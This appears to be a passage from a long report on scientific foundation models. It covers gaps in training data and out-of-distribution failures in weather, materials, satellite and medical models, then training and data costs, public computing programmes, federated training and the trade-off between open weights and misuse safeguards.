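A local record need not lie outside what a global model has learned. A temperature of 40 °C was new to London in July 2022 but is ordinary in many other places. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, set a harder test by removing a kind of event from the training data everywhere. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the historical record.)

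Researchers retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every time at which sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. To check that any failure was not caused by having less data, they trained another version that kept these storms but left out the same amount of other data, chosen at random. They trained each version five times from different random starting parameters and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

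The version trained without strong storms forecast global weather and storm tracks about as well as the others. But the pressure in its storms barely fell below 980 hPa, while a Category 5 storm in ERA5 has a pressure below 970 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. The random-quarter version did fairly well.

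Versions that lacked strong storms only in the North Atlantic, or only in the western Pacific, did much better on storms there, because they had learned from similar ones in other oceans. Training on strong winter storms from outside the tropics did not help, although their pressure falls just as low, because different physics drives them. Varied data therefore helps when it includes events driven by the same physics. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar reason for GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024. Sun and colleagues expect their result to hold for other AI models but tested only FourCastNet.

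Models trained on strong storms can still make them too weak, because ERA5's grid is too coarse to contain a cyclone's peak winds. Chalumeau and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's true position a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare. But WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast underestimated peak winds several days ahead, and their storms resembled ERA5's more than those in the operational analyses used to fine-tune the models.

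Google DeepMind corrected much of this with a little extra data. The model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) trains on about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and about 10 megabytes of observed positions, winds and sizes of nearly 5,000 cyclones, and learns to predict both at once. On storms from 2023 to 2025, it forecast wind strength more accurately than HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model. For 2023 and 2024, its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble.

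Another approach is to impose a physical constraint. *WIND* (2026) reports that AI models started from a climate warmer than their training data drift back towards the old climate as a forecast runs. Its method holds the global average at the warmer level and leaves the model free to arrange the local weather. Without the constraint, the model significantly underestimated the extreme event in the test. But the user has to supply the amount of warming, so the constraint cannot predict it. A constraint must also address the cause of the error. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, forecasts broke the usual balance between wind and pressure near the centre of storms whether or not the model had trained on strong storms, so that imbalance alone cannot explain the failure.

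### Atoms far from equilibrium

The training data for interatomic potentials had a similar gap. To find a material's stable structure, a DFT program moves the atoms step by step until the forces on them nearly vanish. Databases such as the Materials Project recorded these steps, and developers trained potentials on them. Most of the examples are therefore near equilibrium, close to a local energy minimum, while simulations of heat, defects and surfaces involve higher-energy arrangements of atoms.

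*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) tested potentials on 1,000 compounds. The researchers simulated each compound at 1,000 K, picked ten high-energy arrangements of its atoms and compared the potential's forces with DFT's. If the errors were random, a line fitted to the potential's forces plotted against DFT's would have a slope of about 1. The slopes were below 1 in every benchmark, so the potentials systematically underestimated the forces. Researchers call this softening because the simulated material behaves as if its bonds were looser.

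A slope of 0.8, for example, means that every force is 20% too small. Vibration frequencies are proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so they come out 11% too low (√0.8 = 0.89). Atoms also need too little energy to jump to a neighbouring site, so simulations tend to exaggerate how easily they move through the solid.

The 2024 paper proposes fine-tuning to correct the softening. Because the error has the same direction nearly everywhere, a few examples are enough to show which way to correct it. Later developers also added the missing kind of data. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* attributes softening to the lack of non-equilibrium structures, which OMat24 contains in large numbers. Models trained only on OMat24 showed less softening in their energies, forces and vibrations.

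Fine-tuning them on the older near-equilibrium data brought some of the softening back. Developers often do this before they take the Matbench Discovery test, as Meta did with UMA and Hänseroth and Dreßler did with one line of their models. The version that scores lower on that test may therefore be better for simulating hot materials.

*MP-ALOE* (2025) also tested for the softening by moving every atom in 1,000 structures in a random direction by 5% of the average distance between atoms, half the displacement at which a crystal typically melts. Potentials trained on either of two newer datasets, MP-ALOE or MatPES, appeared to have overcome the softening.

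### Satellite images where labels are scarce

Satellites photograph poor countries as often as rich ones, so the gap in satellite data is mostly in the labels. To label an image, someone has to visit the forest or field, or draw its outline, and people have done this far more in some places than in others. The standard tests have the same bias. EuroSAT covers only Europe and PASTIS only France, so high scores on them are weak evidence that a model can identify crops in Malawi.

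A team led by Pierre Ploton showed in *Nature Communications* in 2020 that testing a model close to its training data can hide how poorly it works elsewhere. They used forest inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a random forest, not a foundation model, to estimate the weight of an area's trees from satellite and environmental data. The model explained more than half of the variation when they chose test plots at random, but almost none when they kept test plots well away from training plots. Nearby forests resemble each other, so a model can do well on random plots by learning what the forest is like in each area, which is no use where there are no inventories.

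Global pre-training should reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because the small output part of the model still learns from local labels. The main remedies are more varied labels and fine-tuning on some labels from the region where the model will be used. The sampling of training images also matters, and Prithvi, AlphaEarth and OlmoEarth used samples that were not balanced by country or income. A ministry in a country with few labels needs accuracy figures for that country, not just a global average.

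### X-rays and the hospitals they come from

In medicine, a model can score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. A team led by John Zech tested this in *PLOS Medicine* in 2018 with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and Indiana University. They trained a network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.93 on new patients from those two places but 0.82 on patients from Indiana.

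About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUC of 0.86. Another network could identify an X-ray's hospital more than 99.9% of the time from details such as markings and the type of scanner. A pneumonia detector can therefore score much higher on these X-rays by using the same clues, but they are useless at a third hospital.

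Pooling data from more hospitals does not prevent these errors by itself. In Zech's experiments, mixing sites with very different rates of pneumonia improved the score on new data from the same mix but not on data from other hospitals. Developers also have to balance the data so that the model cannot use the hospital to predict the disease, or fine-tune the model on local patients and test it on other patients from the same hospital.

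Some newer models have performed better in new settings. Delphi-2M lost little accuracy in Denmark, although it relies on coded diagnoses, which don't contain the scanner-specific patterns that images can. Even within a single health system, training data can underrepresent some patients. For example, Epic required patients to have had two face-to-face visits, which probably excluded many people with poor access to care.

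### Tests that reveal a gap

Developers usually miss gaps because they split training and test data at random. Test data should differ from training data in the way that real use will. Weather developers hold out whole years for testing, because an hour taken from the middle of a training week would be nearly identical to the hours around it. Chemists can hold out an element or a class of compound, and mapmakers can hold out a whole region. A hospital can test a model on its own recent patients before using it.

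Users also need separate results for each group, with enough cases in each to be informative. If a minority makes up 2% of 1,000 test patients and a disease affects 5% of that minority, the expected number of cases in the group is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1. That is too few, so a test for small groups has to over-sample them. Users need separate results for each variable too, as the uneven scaling of weather models showed.

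The direction of errors can be more informative than their size. With both softening and weak cyclones, predictions fall further short as the true value becomes more extreme. The forecaster's dilemma can produce the same pattern in a forecast of averages, so for weather it is safer to compare forecast probabilities with observed frequencies. A record should be broken in about 30% of the cases where a model gives it a 30% chance.

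If a model fails such a test, the National Academies recommend confining it to the conditions where the evidence is good enough. Elsewhere it can run in "shadow mode", in which people log its outputs but don't act on them until it passes. For control of a power grid or a fusion reactor, the committee also wants automatic checks for unfamiliar inputs and a conservative backup system that takes over when such inputs appear.

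### Chaotic weather and thin data

Ideally, a model's output would show users when conditions are unlike its training data. Kieckhefen and colleagues separate two kinds of forecast uncertainty in BEAST, the weather model that draws its parameters at random. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the atmosphere's chaos, in which tiny differences today lead to different weather next week, however good the model is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete training data, which leave several sets of parameters equally plausible. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

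BEAST represents uncertainty from chaos by feeding 32 random numbers into the network for each forecast, and uncertainty from limited data by drawing different sets of parameters. For example, one set of parameters might predict 30 and 34 °C with two sets of random numbers, while another predicts 38 and 42 °C. Within each pair, the forecasts differ from their average by 2 °C, a variance of 4. The two averages, 32 and 40 °C, differ from the overall average of 36 °C by 4 °C, a variance of 16. The parameters therefore account for four fifths of the total variance of 20. A forecaster could take this as a sign that the model has learned from too few similar cases. If the parameter sets agreed and the random numbers caused the spread, the weather itself would be hard to predict.

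Alet and colleagues capture the second kind more simply. They train several networks from different random starting parameters and treat disagreement among them as a sign of thin data. BEAST keeps its calculation feasible by approximating its parameters as independent of one another.

Neither method can detect an error that all the data share. If ERA5 makes every cyclone too weak, the parameter draws will all agree on winds that are too low. The tests of BEAST on extremes also cover only three events: a heat wave and a freeze in Europe in 2022, and an Australian cyclone in 2020. It forecast all three well, but they are too few to show that its spread widens reliably in unfamiliar weather.

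### Who bears the risk

ERA5 and OMat24 are public, so anyone can look for gaps in them, but only Epic and its partners can count how many patients like a given one are in the data behind Curiosity. According to Physics World, Zhang says some of the newest weather models come from large technology companies and are not publicly available either.

Outsiders can sometimes test a model without access to it. The October studies could test WeatherNext 2 because Google publishes its past forecasts, and Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that such archives help independent comparison more than open weights do. But an archive shows only failures that have already happened. Running an experiment like Sun's, which removes events from the training data and retrains the model, requires that data, the code and enough computing power.

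When only the builder can inspect the training data, the users who suffer most from its gaps know less about them than the builder does. Errors in weather forecasts at least become visible within days, when everyone can see whether the storm was stronger than forecast. But a patient whom a model wrongly ranks as low risk may not get a test, and nobody may connect a later diagnosis with the model. A hospital that cannot examine the training data can still run the model on its own past patients, whose outcomes it knows, and make the purchase depend on the results for each patient group.

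## Who can build these models, and what would let more people do so?

Renting the computers for the final training run of a scientific foundation model costs from about $20 to about $10 million. For most of these models, obstacles such as the cost of new data, the need for hospital permission or a shortage of skilled staff keep other builders out, rather than the price of that run.

### The price of the final run

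Papers usually report chips and days instead of money. IFP estimates that training GenCast on 32 of Google's TPUv5 chips for five days probably cost around $10,000, or about $2.60 for each of the 3,840 chip-hours. The table uses this price to estimate the cost of every run except Evo 2, for which IFP gives a separate estimate. Older chips rent for less and do less work per hour, so any single figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

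The running times of four of the weather models come from *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), which lists the developers and training compute of 12 well-known systems. AIFS-CRPS is the ensemble version of ECMWF's AI model, and NVIDIA developed FourCastNet 3.

| Model | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILMlip, small and largest (atoms) | not reported | 6.9 and 35 | $18 and $90 |
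| Berkeley, 204 million parameters (weather) | 32 GPUs, 6 hours | 192 | $500 |
| NCS (seismic surveys) | not reported | 250 | $650 |
| GenCast (weather) | 32 TPUs, 5 days | 3,840 | $10,000 |
| Aurora (weather) | 32 GPUs, 2.5 weeks | 13,400 | $35,000 |
| GraphCast (weather) | 32 TPUs, 4 weeks | 21,500 | $56,000 |
| AIFS-CRPS (weather) | 64 GPUs, 4 days; then 128 GPUs, 7 days | 27,600 | $72,000 |
| Prithvi-EO-2.0, larger (land) | 240 GPUs, 10 days | 58,000 | $150,000 |
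| FourCastNet 3 (weather) | up to 1,024 GPUs, 101 hours | 89,600 | $230,000 |
| UMA (atoms) | 256 GPUs, 21 days | 129,000 | $340,000 |
| BEAST, finished model (weather) | 1,536 GPUs, 11.6 days | 428,000 | $1.1 million |
| AERIS, 40 billion parameters (weather), projected | 60,480 GPUs, 15–17 hours | 0.9–1.0 million | $2.4–2.6 million |
| Evo 2 (DNA) | about 2,000 GPUs | not reported | about $10 million |

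The Berkeley model matched GraphCast with less than a hundredth of the chip-hours. It needed about a twelfth of the FLOPs, and each GPU did roughly nine times as much arithmetic per hour as one of GraphCast's TPUs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that GraphCast's graph network spends much of its time waiting for memory, and that it recomputed activations to save space. They also benefited from earlier work showing that the approach worked.

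Potentials for atoms show a similar spread in computing time. The largest ILMlip model came within 0.03 of the leader's score on Matbench Discovery after 35 GPU-hours, about a day and a half on one GPU. The leader took 3,600 GPU-hours. Hänseroth and Dreßler report that a third potential near the top of the ranking took more than 20,000.

BEAST took a lot of computing power to train because it processed every example 96 times with different random parameters. Kieckhefen and colleagues measured about 514 watts per GPU while training a larger version. At that power, the GPUs in the finished run would have used about 220 MWh, about 50 times the electricity that Ai2 used to train and fine-tune all four sizes of OlmoEarth.

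Nobody has carried out the AERIS run in the table. Hatanpää and colleagues estimate that it would take about 15 hours, but at their measured speed of 50 examples a second it would take nearly 17. They expect full training of a 13-billion-parameter version to need 1.5 million node-hours, which would cost about $23 million to rent at six GPUs per node.

### Experiments, discarded runs and staff

The cost of the final run doesn't include the work that led to it. The Berkeley team, for example, also trained two much larger models and repeated part of the largest run. If the GPUs worked as fast in those three runs as in the final one, which took 192 GPU-hours, the three took about 11,000 GPU-hours, nearly 60 times as many, and renting the GPUs for them would have cost about $29,000, compared with $500.

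Few papers publish such totals, and the published ones are incomplete. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes image models of human brain tissue, which, like BEAST, were trained on JUPITER. Pre-training took 315,973 accelerator-hours, and 124 small tests of what the models had learned took another 32,751. These figures exclude training attempts that the team later replaced and time spent loading data and making predictions. IFP recommends publishing failed attempts too, so that other groups do not repeat them.

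None of these papers reports salaries, so any figure for staff costs is a guess. If each of the Berkeley paper's six authors worked on it full time for three months and cost the laboratory $150,000 a year, their time cost $225,000, far more than the computing.

People who can build these models are also hard to find. IFP argues that successful models need developers who know both machine learning and the relevant science. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has a doctorate in theoretical chemistry, and professors of computational biology, bioengineering and chemical engineering led the work on Evo 2. IFP suggests that funders place machine-learning engineers in scientific groups and pay for training programmes at the national laboratories, which have both supercomputers and experts.

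### What the data cost, and whom that excludes

Adding the cost of the data changes the order. In chemistry, OMol25, one of the five datasets used to train UMA, would cost about $66 million to generate at one cent per core-hour. That is roughly 200 times the price of renting the computing power for UMA's training run.

| Field | Who pays for the data | Final run | Main obstacle for a new builder |
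|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Governments, which give the data away | $500 to $1.1 million | Skilled staff and time for experiments |
| Molecules and materials | Mostly Meta for the largest sets, which are free to use | $18 to $340,000 | Calculating new kinds of labels |
| Land surface | Governments, which give the images away | $3,000 to $150,000 | Labels from the region of interest |
| Underground | Oil and gas companies, which keep most surveys | about $650 for one NCS model | Ownership of the surveys |
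| Medicine | Hospitals and health systems, as part of treatment | perhaps $85,000 for Epic's largest | Permission to use records |
| DNA | Public funders, through open archives | about $10 million for Evo 2 | Computing |

A university can build a weather model by downloading the training data and renting chips for the price of a small grant. A chemistry group can do the same if it uses structures that others have already calculated. A group that wants coupled-cluster labels, or a class of compounds missing from the public datasets, first has to find the computing power to produce that data.

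Epic has not published what its training run cost, but the cost can be estimated from the run's size. The billion-parameter model processed 1.7 trillion tokens, which at six FLOPs per parameter per token is about 10²² FLOPs. At the speed the Berkeley GPUs reached, that would take some 33,000 GPU-hours and cost $85,000. A university hospital could raise that sum, but it could not get the records of 118 million patients. The contrast is sharper for models of the subsurface, which need only a few hundred dollars of computing but also need surveys that companies have no reason to share.

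The DNA model Evo 2 was trained on a public collection of genetic sequences from all domains of life, but training it took about 2,000 H100 GPUs, which NVIDIA gave the developers access to. IFP says that computing on this scale is out of reach for most academic researchers.

### Who builds them now

Technology companies built or helped build most of the well-known models. Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA or Huawei developed or co-developed eight of the 12 weather and climate systems that Mozaffari and colleagues list. ECMWF built two, the Shanghai AI Laboratory built one, and Fudan University built one with China's weather service. Companies also lead in chemistry and medicine, with Meta's potentials and Epic's models of health records.

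Public institutions tend to train models on supercomputers that they or their partners already run, as Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley Lab in the United States, Jülich in Germany and the Chinese Academy of Sciences all did. Universities mostly take part as partners, with exceptions such as Ilmenau, whose potentials needed little computing. Ai2 is unusual in having both the computing power to train models on satellite data and a policy of releasing everything.

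All 12 systems on the weather list come from North America, Europe or China. Mozaffari and colleagues also list 22 supercomputing centres for weather and climate: eight in Europe, six in North America, five in Asia and three in Oceania. The list is a selection, but it includes no centres in Africa or South America. Mozaffari and colleagues conclude that the concentration of hardware restricts foundation models to organisations with exascale computing and specialised engineers.

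Their own table of training costs weakens half of that argument. Aurora trained on 32 GPUs, GenCast on 32 TPUs and ECMWF's first AI model on 64 GPUs for a week, all far below exascale. The engineers and the experiments before the final run matter more. Money still matters where a $50,000 grant is large, internet connections are slow, or researchers have no nearby data centre. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a count showing that only 32 countries host the largest kind of AI data centre.

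A weather service in a low-income country that overcame all this would still train on ERA5, which uses few measurements from such countries. Mozaffari and colleagues cite one finding that a seven-day temperature forecast in rich countries is more accurate than a one-day forecast in poor ones, and another that ECMWF's AI model improved forecasts more in wealthier and more densely populated regions. They therefore want more of the money to go to observing stations, even though a network takes longer to build than a computer. Judging by the ledger, that is probably right for weather, where computing is already the cheaper part.

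### Getting time on a supercomputer

BEAST, AERIS and the Berkeley study used publicly funded supercomputers rather than rented chips. Researchers normally apply for time on these machines by submitting a proposal.

The Berkeley team won an award from the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, a US Department of Energy programme that grants time on the department's largest machines. Another programme, which helps scientists adapt their software to Berkeley Lab's Perlmutter supercomputer, also supported the team. Kieckhefen and colleagues used JUPITER through an early-access programme for selected projects while the machine was still being finished. Hatanpää and colleagues used Argonne's own machine and, for a smaller test, LUMI in Finland, so public computing in one region sometimes serves researchers from another.

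Teams have to share these machines with other projects and work within usage limits. LUMI's standard queue accepts jobs of up to 1,024 nodes, so the AERIS team had to use fewer pipeline stages. BEAST's finished run occupied about 6.5% of JUPITER for more than 11 days, and many other projects want to use that machine.

The software also has to suit the hardware. JUPITER has NVIDIA chips, LUMI has AMD chips and Argonne's Aurora has Intel chips. On Aurora, the AERIS team sped up training by sending messages between nodes while the GPUs were still computing, but the same method caused the program to hang on other systems. Kieckhefen's co-authors included staff from NVIDIA and from the centres that run JUPITER and LUMI. A group without such colleagues could win the same number of computing hours and get much less done.

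Some researchers instead get donated computing, as the Evo 2 team did from NVIDIA. This is quick, but the company chooses which projects get it.

### Public computing programmes

Governments have started several programmes to widen access. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and software from government agencies and companies. IFP counts NAIRR among the main public resources for building scientific models, but warns that funders do not know how much computing these models need and suggests that they survey developers before buying it.

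At $2.60 an hour, $1 million buys about 385,000 GPU-hours. Going by the ledger, that would pay for roughly 18 runs the size of GraphCast's or 2,000 the size of Berkeley's, but not quite one the size of BEAST's. Allocations of a few thousand GPU-hours could therefore support much of the work on weather and materials, provided they also cover the experiments. They would be far too small for a group that wants to build a model on the scale of Evo 2.

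Another American programme pays for the models themselves. In August 2025, NSF committed $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to a project led by Ai2, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA and NSF Partner to Build Fully Open AI Models for Science* (2025). Ai2 will train language models on scientific literature. It will release the models, training data, code and evaluations, as it has already done with OlmoEarth. Its partners include the University of Hawaii at Hilo and the University of New Mexico as well as larger research universities. But a model trained on papers will help chemists and biologists more than weather forecasters, whose data are not in the papers.

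The Department of Energy's broader Genesis Mission, announced in autumn 2025, aims to connect the country's supercomputers, experimental facilities, datasets and AI tools in one platform, and to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. AZoM's *SLAC'S Premier Facilities And Record-Setting Datasets Fuel DOE Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the contribution of SLAC, a laboratory in California. Its data centre already serves more than two dozen of the department's projects. Its X-ray laser will produce up to 40 terabytes of data a second, and the laboratory also hosts data from the Rubin Observatory, which will collect up to 30 petabytes over ten years.

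No university could store the laser's output, let alone train a model on it, so a shared platform makes sense for such data. How many more people can build models as a result depends on whether researchers outside the national laboratories and their partners can use the platform on equal terms.

The EU is setting up "AI factories" around its public supercomputers to give researchers and companies computing time and expert help. One of them, the JUPITER AI Factory, helped to fund BEAST, a finished model with published tests against ECMWF's ensemble. The BEAST team had strong connections to the JUPITER supercomputer, since Jülich staff helped to write the paper.

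China has put more of its effort into one central model. The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne Omni in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. According to People's Daily Online's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026), the team wrote 8 million examples of scientific reasoning covering more than 200 tasks. It also linked several kinds of supercomputer to run simulations in quantum chemistry and molecular dynamics, which supply more training data. Other researchers can use the platform to build their own specialised models, and the academy reports uses in mechanics, astronomy and chemistry. The announcement gives no costs or test scores, so ScienceOne Omni is harder to assess than the academy's potential MatRIS-MoE, whose developers published its errors.

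### Paying for data

Public data have the better record. IFP's examples of successful models all depend on them: AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank and GenBank, GenCast on ERA5, and the materials models GNoME and MatterGen on the Materials Project. But a public dataset can take decades to lead to a successful model. Scientists founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971, and AlphaFold 2 won the main contest in protein structure prediction in 2020. Nobody could have cited that use in 1971 to justify the archive.

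The OpenAI Foundation's grants of more than $125 million, about twice the estimated cost of OMol25, follow this model. Mahajan and Trefethen say some valuable datasets never appear because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. The foundation looks for data that are scarce, that come from direct measurements instead of proxies, or that follow biology through several connected steps.

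One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will measure how small molecules enter and move around the body. Drug developers need to predict this, and poor predictions contribute to the 90% failure rate of drug candidates in clinical trials. OpenADMET will also run competitions in which the organisers withhold the answers. This avoids a weakness of the Zelinsky Institute's comparison, where a general-purpose model could have memorised published values.

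Another grant funds CTD Commons, which will try to acquire and publish companies' files on drugs that failed or were shelved. A company compiles such a file when it applies to test or sell a drug. The file covers the drug's toxicity, its manufacture and the company's correspondence with the regulator, and very little of it is ever published. Companies may share these files more readily than those for successful drugs, since they have less to protect. The foundation announced these grants in September 2026, so it is too early to judge them.

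IFP also proposes cheaper steps, such as workshops to agree on data formats and funding for staff to manage data. Many funders and journals require scientists to publish their data but offer no standard format, so each laboratory invents its own and outsiders struggle to combine the results. Some datasets that cost millions of dollars to produce go largely unused for this reason. The proposed steps would make existing measurements available for training without new experiments.

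IFP supports automated laboratories for making new measurements. In these laboratories, robots run the experiments and a model can choose the next one. They work best when researchers already know which conditions to vary. Exploratory work still needs people, and a laboratory built for batteries cannot easily switch to proteins.

Access to public data can also be restricted. Mozaffari and colleagues say commercialisation and budget cuts threaten free climate data, and cite a warning that restrictions would hurt low-income countries most. A group that can train a weather model for $500 can do so only while ERA5 remains free.

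### Starting from someone else's model

Open weights spread the cost of pre-training over everyone who uses the model. Fine-tuning each version of ClimaX, a climate model from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, took 15 hours on eight GPUs, which is 120 GPU-hours, or about $300. Where the training data are private, as with Prov-GigaPath, open weights also let outsiders use a model trained on data they can't get.

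Running a model can cost more than fine-tuning it. Hänseroth and Dreßler timed simulations of 10,000 copper atoms on one GPU. Simulating a nanosecond, which is a million steps, took their small model less than 15 minutes and would take MACE-OMAT-0, a widely used potential, about nine days. At $2.60 an hour, the small model's run costs about 60 cents and MACE-OMAT-0's would cost about $570. A student who needs a hundred such simulations can afford only the small model, even though both are free to download.

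The small model is less accurate. On Matbench Discovery it scored 0.79, against 0.85 for a potential with the same design as MACE-OMAT-0. It did worse on heat conduction, where its error was 0.63, against 0.08 for the leading model (0 is perfect). Hänseroth and Dreßler argue that fine-tuning removes much of the difference for a particular material, while each step still takes the same amount of computation.

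Uses that affect safety require more than a model's weights. The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025) asks developers to record the exact training data, random seeds, hardware, software and code behind a model, so that others can reproduce it. It would also require new tests after any change, including fine-tuning, to a model that controls a power grid or a fusion reactor. A small group may therefore be able to afford to adapt a model but not to get it approved.

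### Training without pooling the data

Hospitals that cannot share records can still train a model together through federated training. A coordinator sends every hospital the same starting parameters. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a while, then sends back the updated parameters but not the records. The coordinator averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and sends the result to the hospitals for the next round.

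Suppose that hospital A, with 30,000 patients, returns a value of 2.0 for some parameter, and hospital B, with 10,000, returns 3.0. The new shared value is

(30,000 × 2.0 + 10,000 × 3.0) / 40,000 = 2.25

A billion-parameter model takes up 4 GB at 32 bits per parameter, so each round is a modest download.

There is good evidence that the method works for a single task. In 2021, Ittai Dayan and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that 20 institutions had used it to train a model to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. Its average AUC was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site. A foundation model would be far larger and broader, and training one this way would take many more rounds and more computing at every hospital.

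Other difficulties grow with the number of partners. Hospitals code the same illness differently, so they have to agree on a vocabulary before they start. Their patients also differ, so training at different hospitals can push the model's parameters in opposite directions between rounds. The updates can reveal information about individual patients, as finished models can, and need the same defences.

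Epic avoided all this by pooling de-identified records that its customers already kept in its software. Federated training is more useful to hospitals that use different software or are in different countries. Oil companies could in principle use it for their seismic surveys too, but a company with a large archive would help its rivals more than itself.

The National Academies propose a related arrangement for testing, in which national laboratories and companies could evaluate models on shared test systems without revealing their intellectual property to one another. This would help test commercial models whose weights are secret, but it would not let outsiders build on them.

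### Limits on openness

Not everything can be public. Patient records need protection even without names, and Mahajan and Trefethen, who want data to be broadly accessible, accept privacy as a limit. Companies keep surveys, drug data and model weights to themselves because they paid for them. Public money can buy some of that information, as CTD Commons hopes to do, but banning secrecy outright would give companies less reason to collect it.

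Models for biology and chemistry also carry a risk of misuse. A model that helps design a medicine may also help someone design a harmful virus or chemical, and it could give a novice some of an expert's abilities. IFP recommends that developers and funders in these fields consider testing models for dangerous abilities before release, giving access in tiers, checking who the users are and planning for incidents. TechRepublic also raises the concern that open chemistry models could be misused.

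These safeguards conflict with open weights. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can check each user and cut off anyone who abuses it. Once the weights are public, the developer can do neither, and anyone with enough skill can fine-tune the model to undo its built-in safeguards. Publishing the training data also lets others train a model without the safeguards.

The risk is concentrated in a few kinds of data. A weather archive or a set of crop maps gives little help to someone who wants to make a pathogen, so there is no safety reason to restrict most of the models in the ledger. When part of a dataset is hazardous, funders can keep that part in a secure system and publish the rest. To train on the restricted part, a university would have to apply for access and do the work inside that system, as many researchers already do with patient records.
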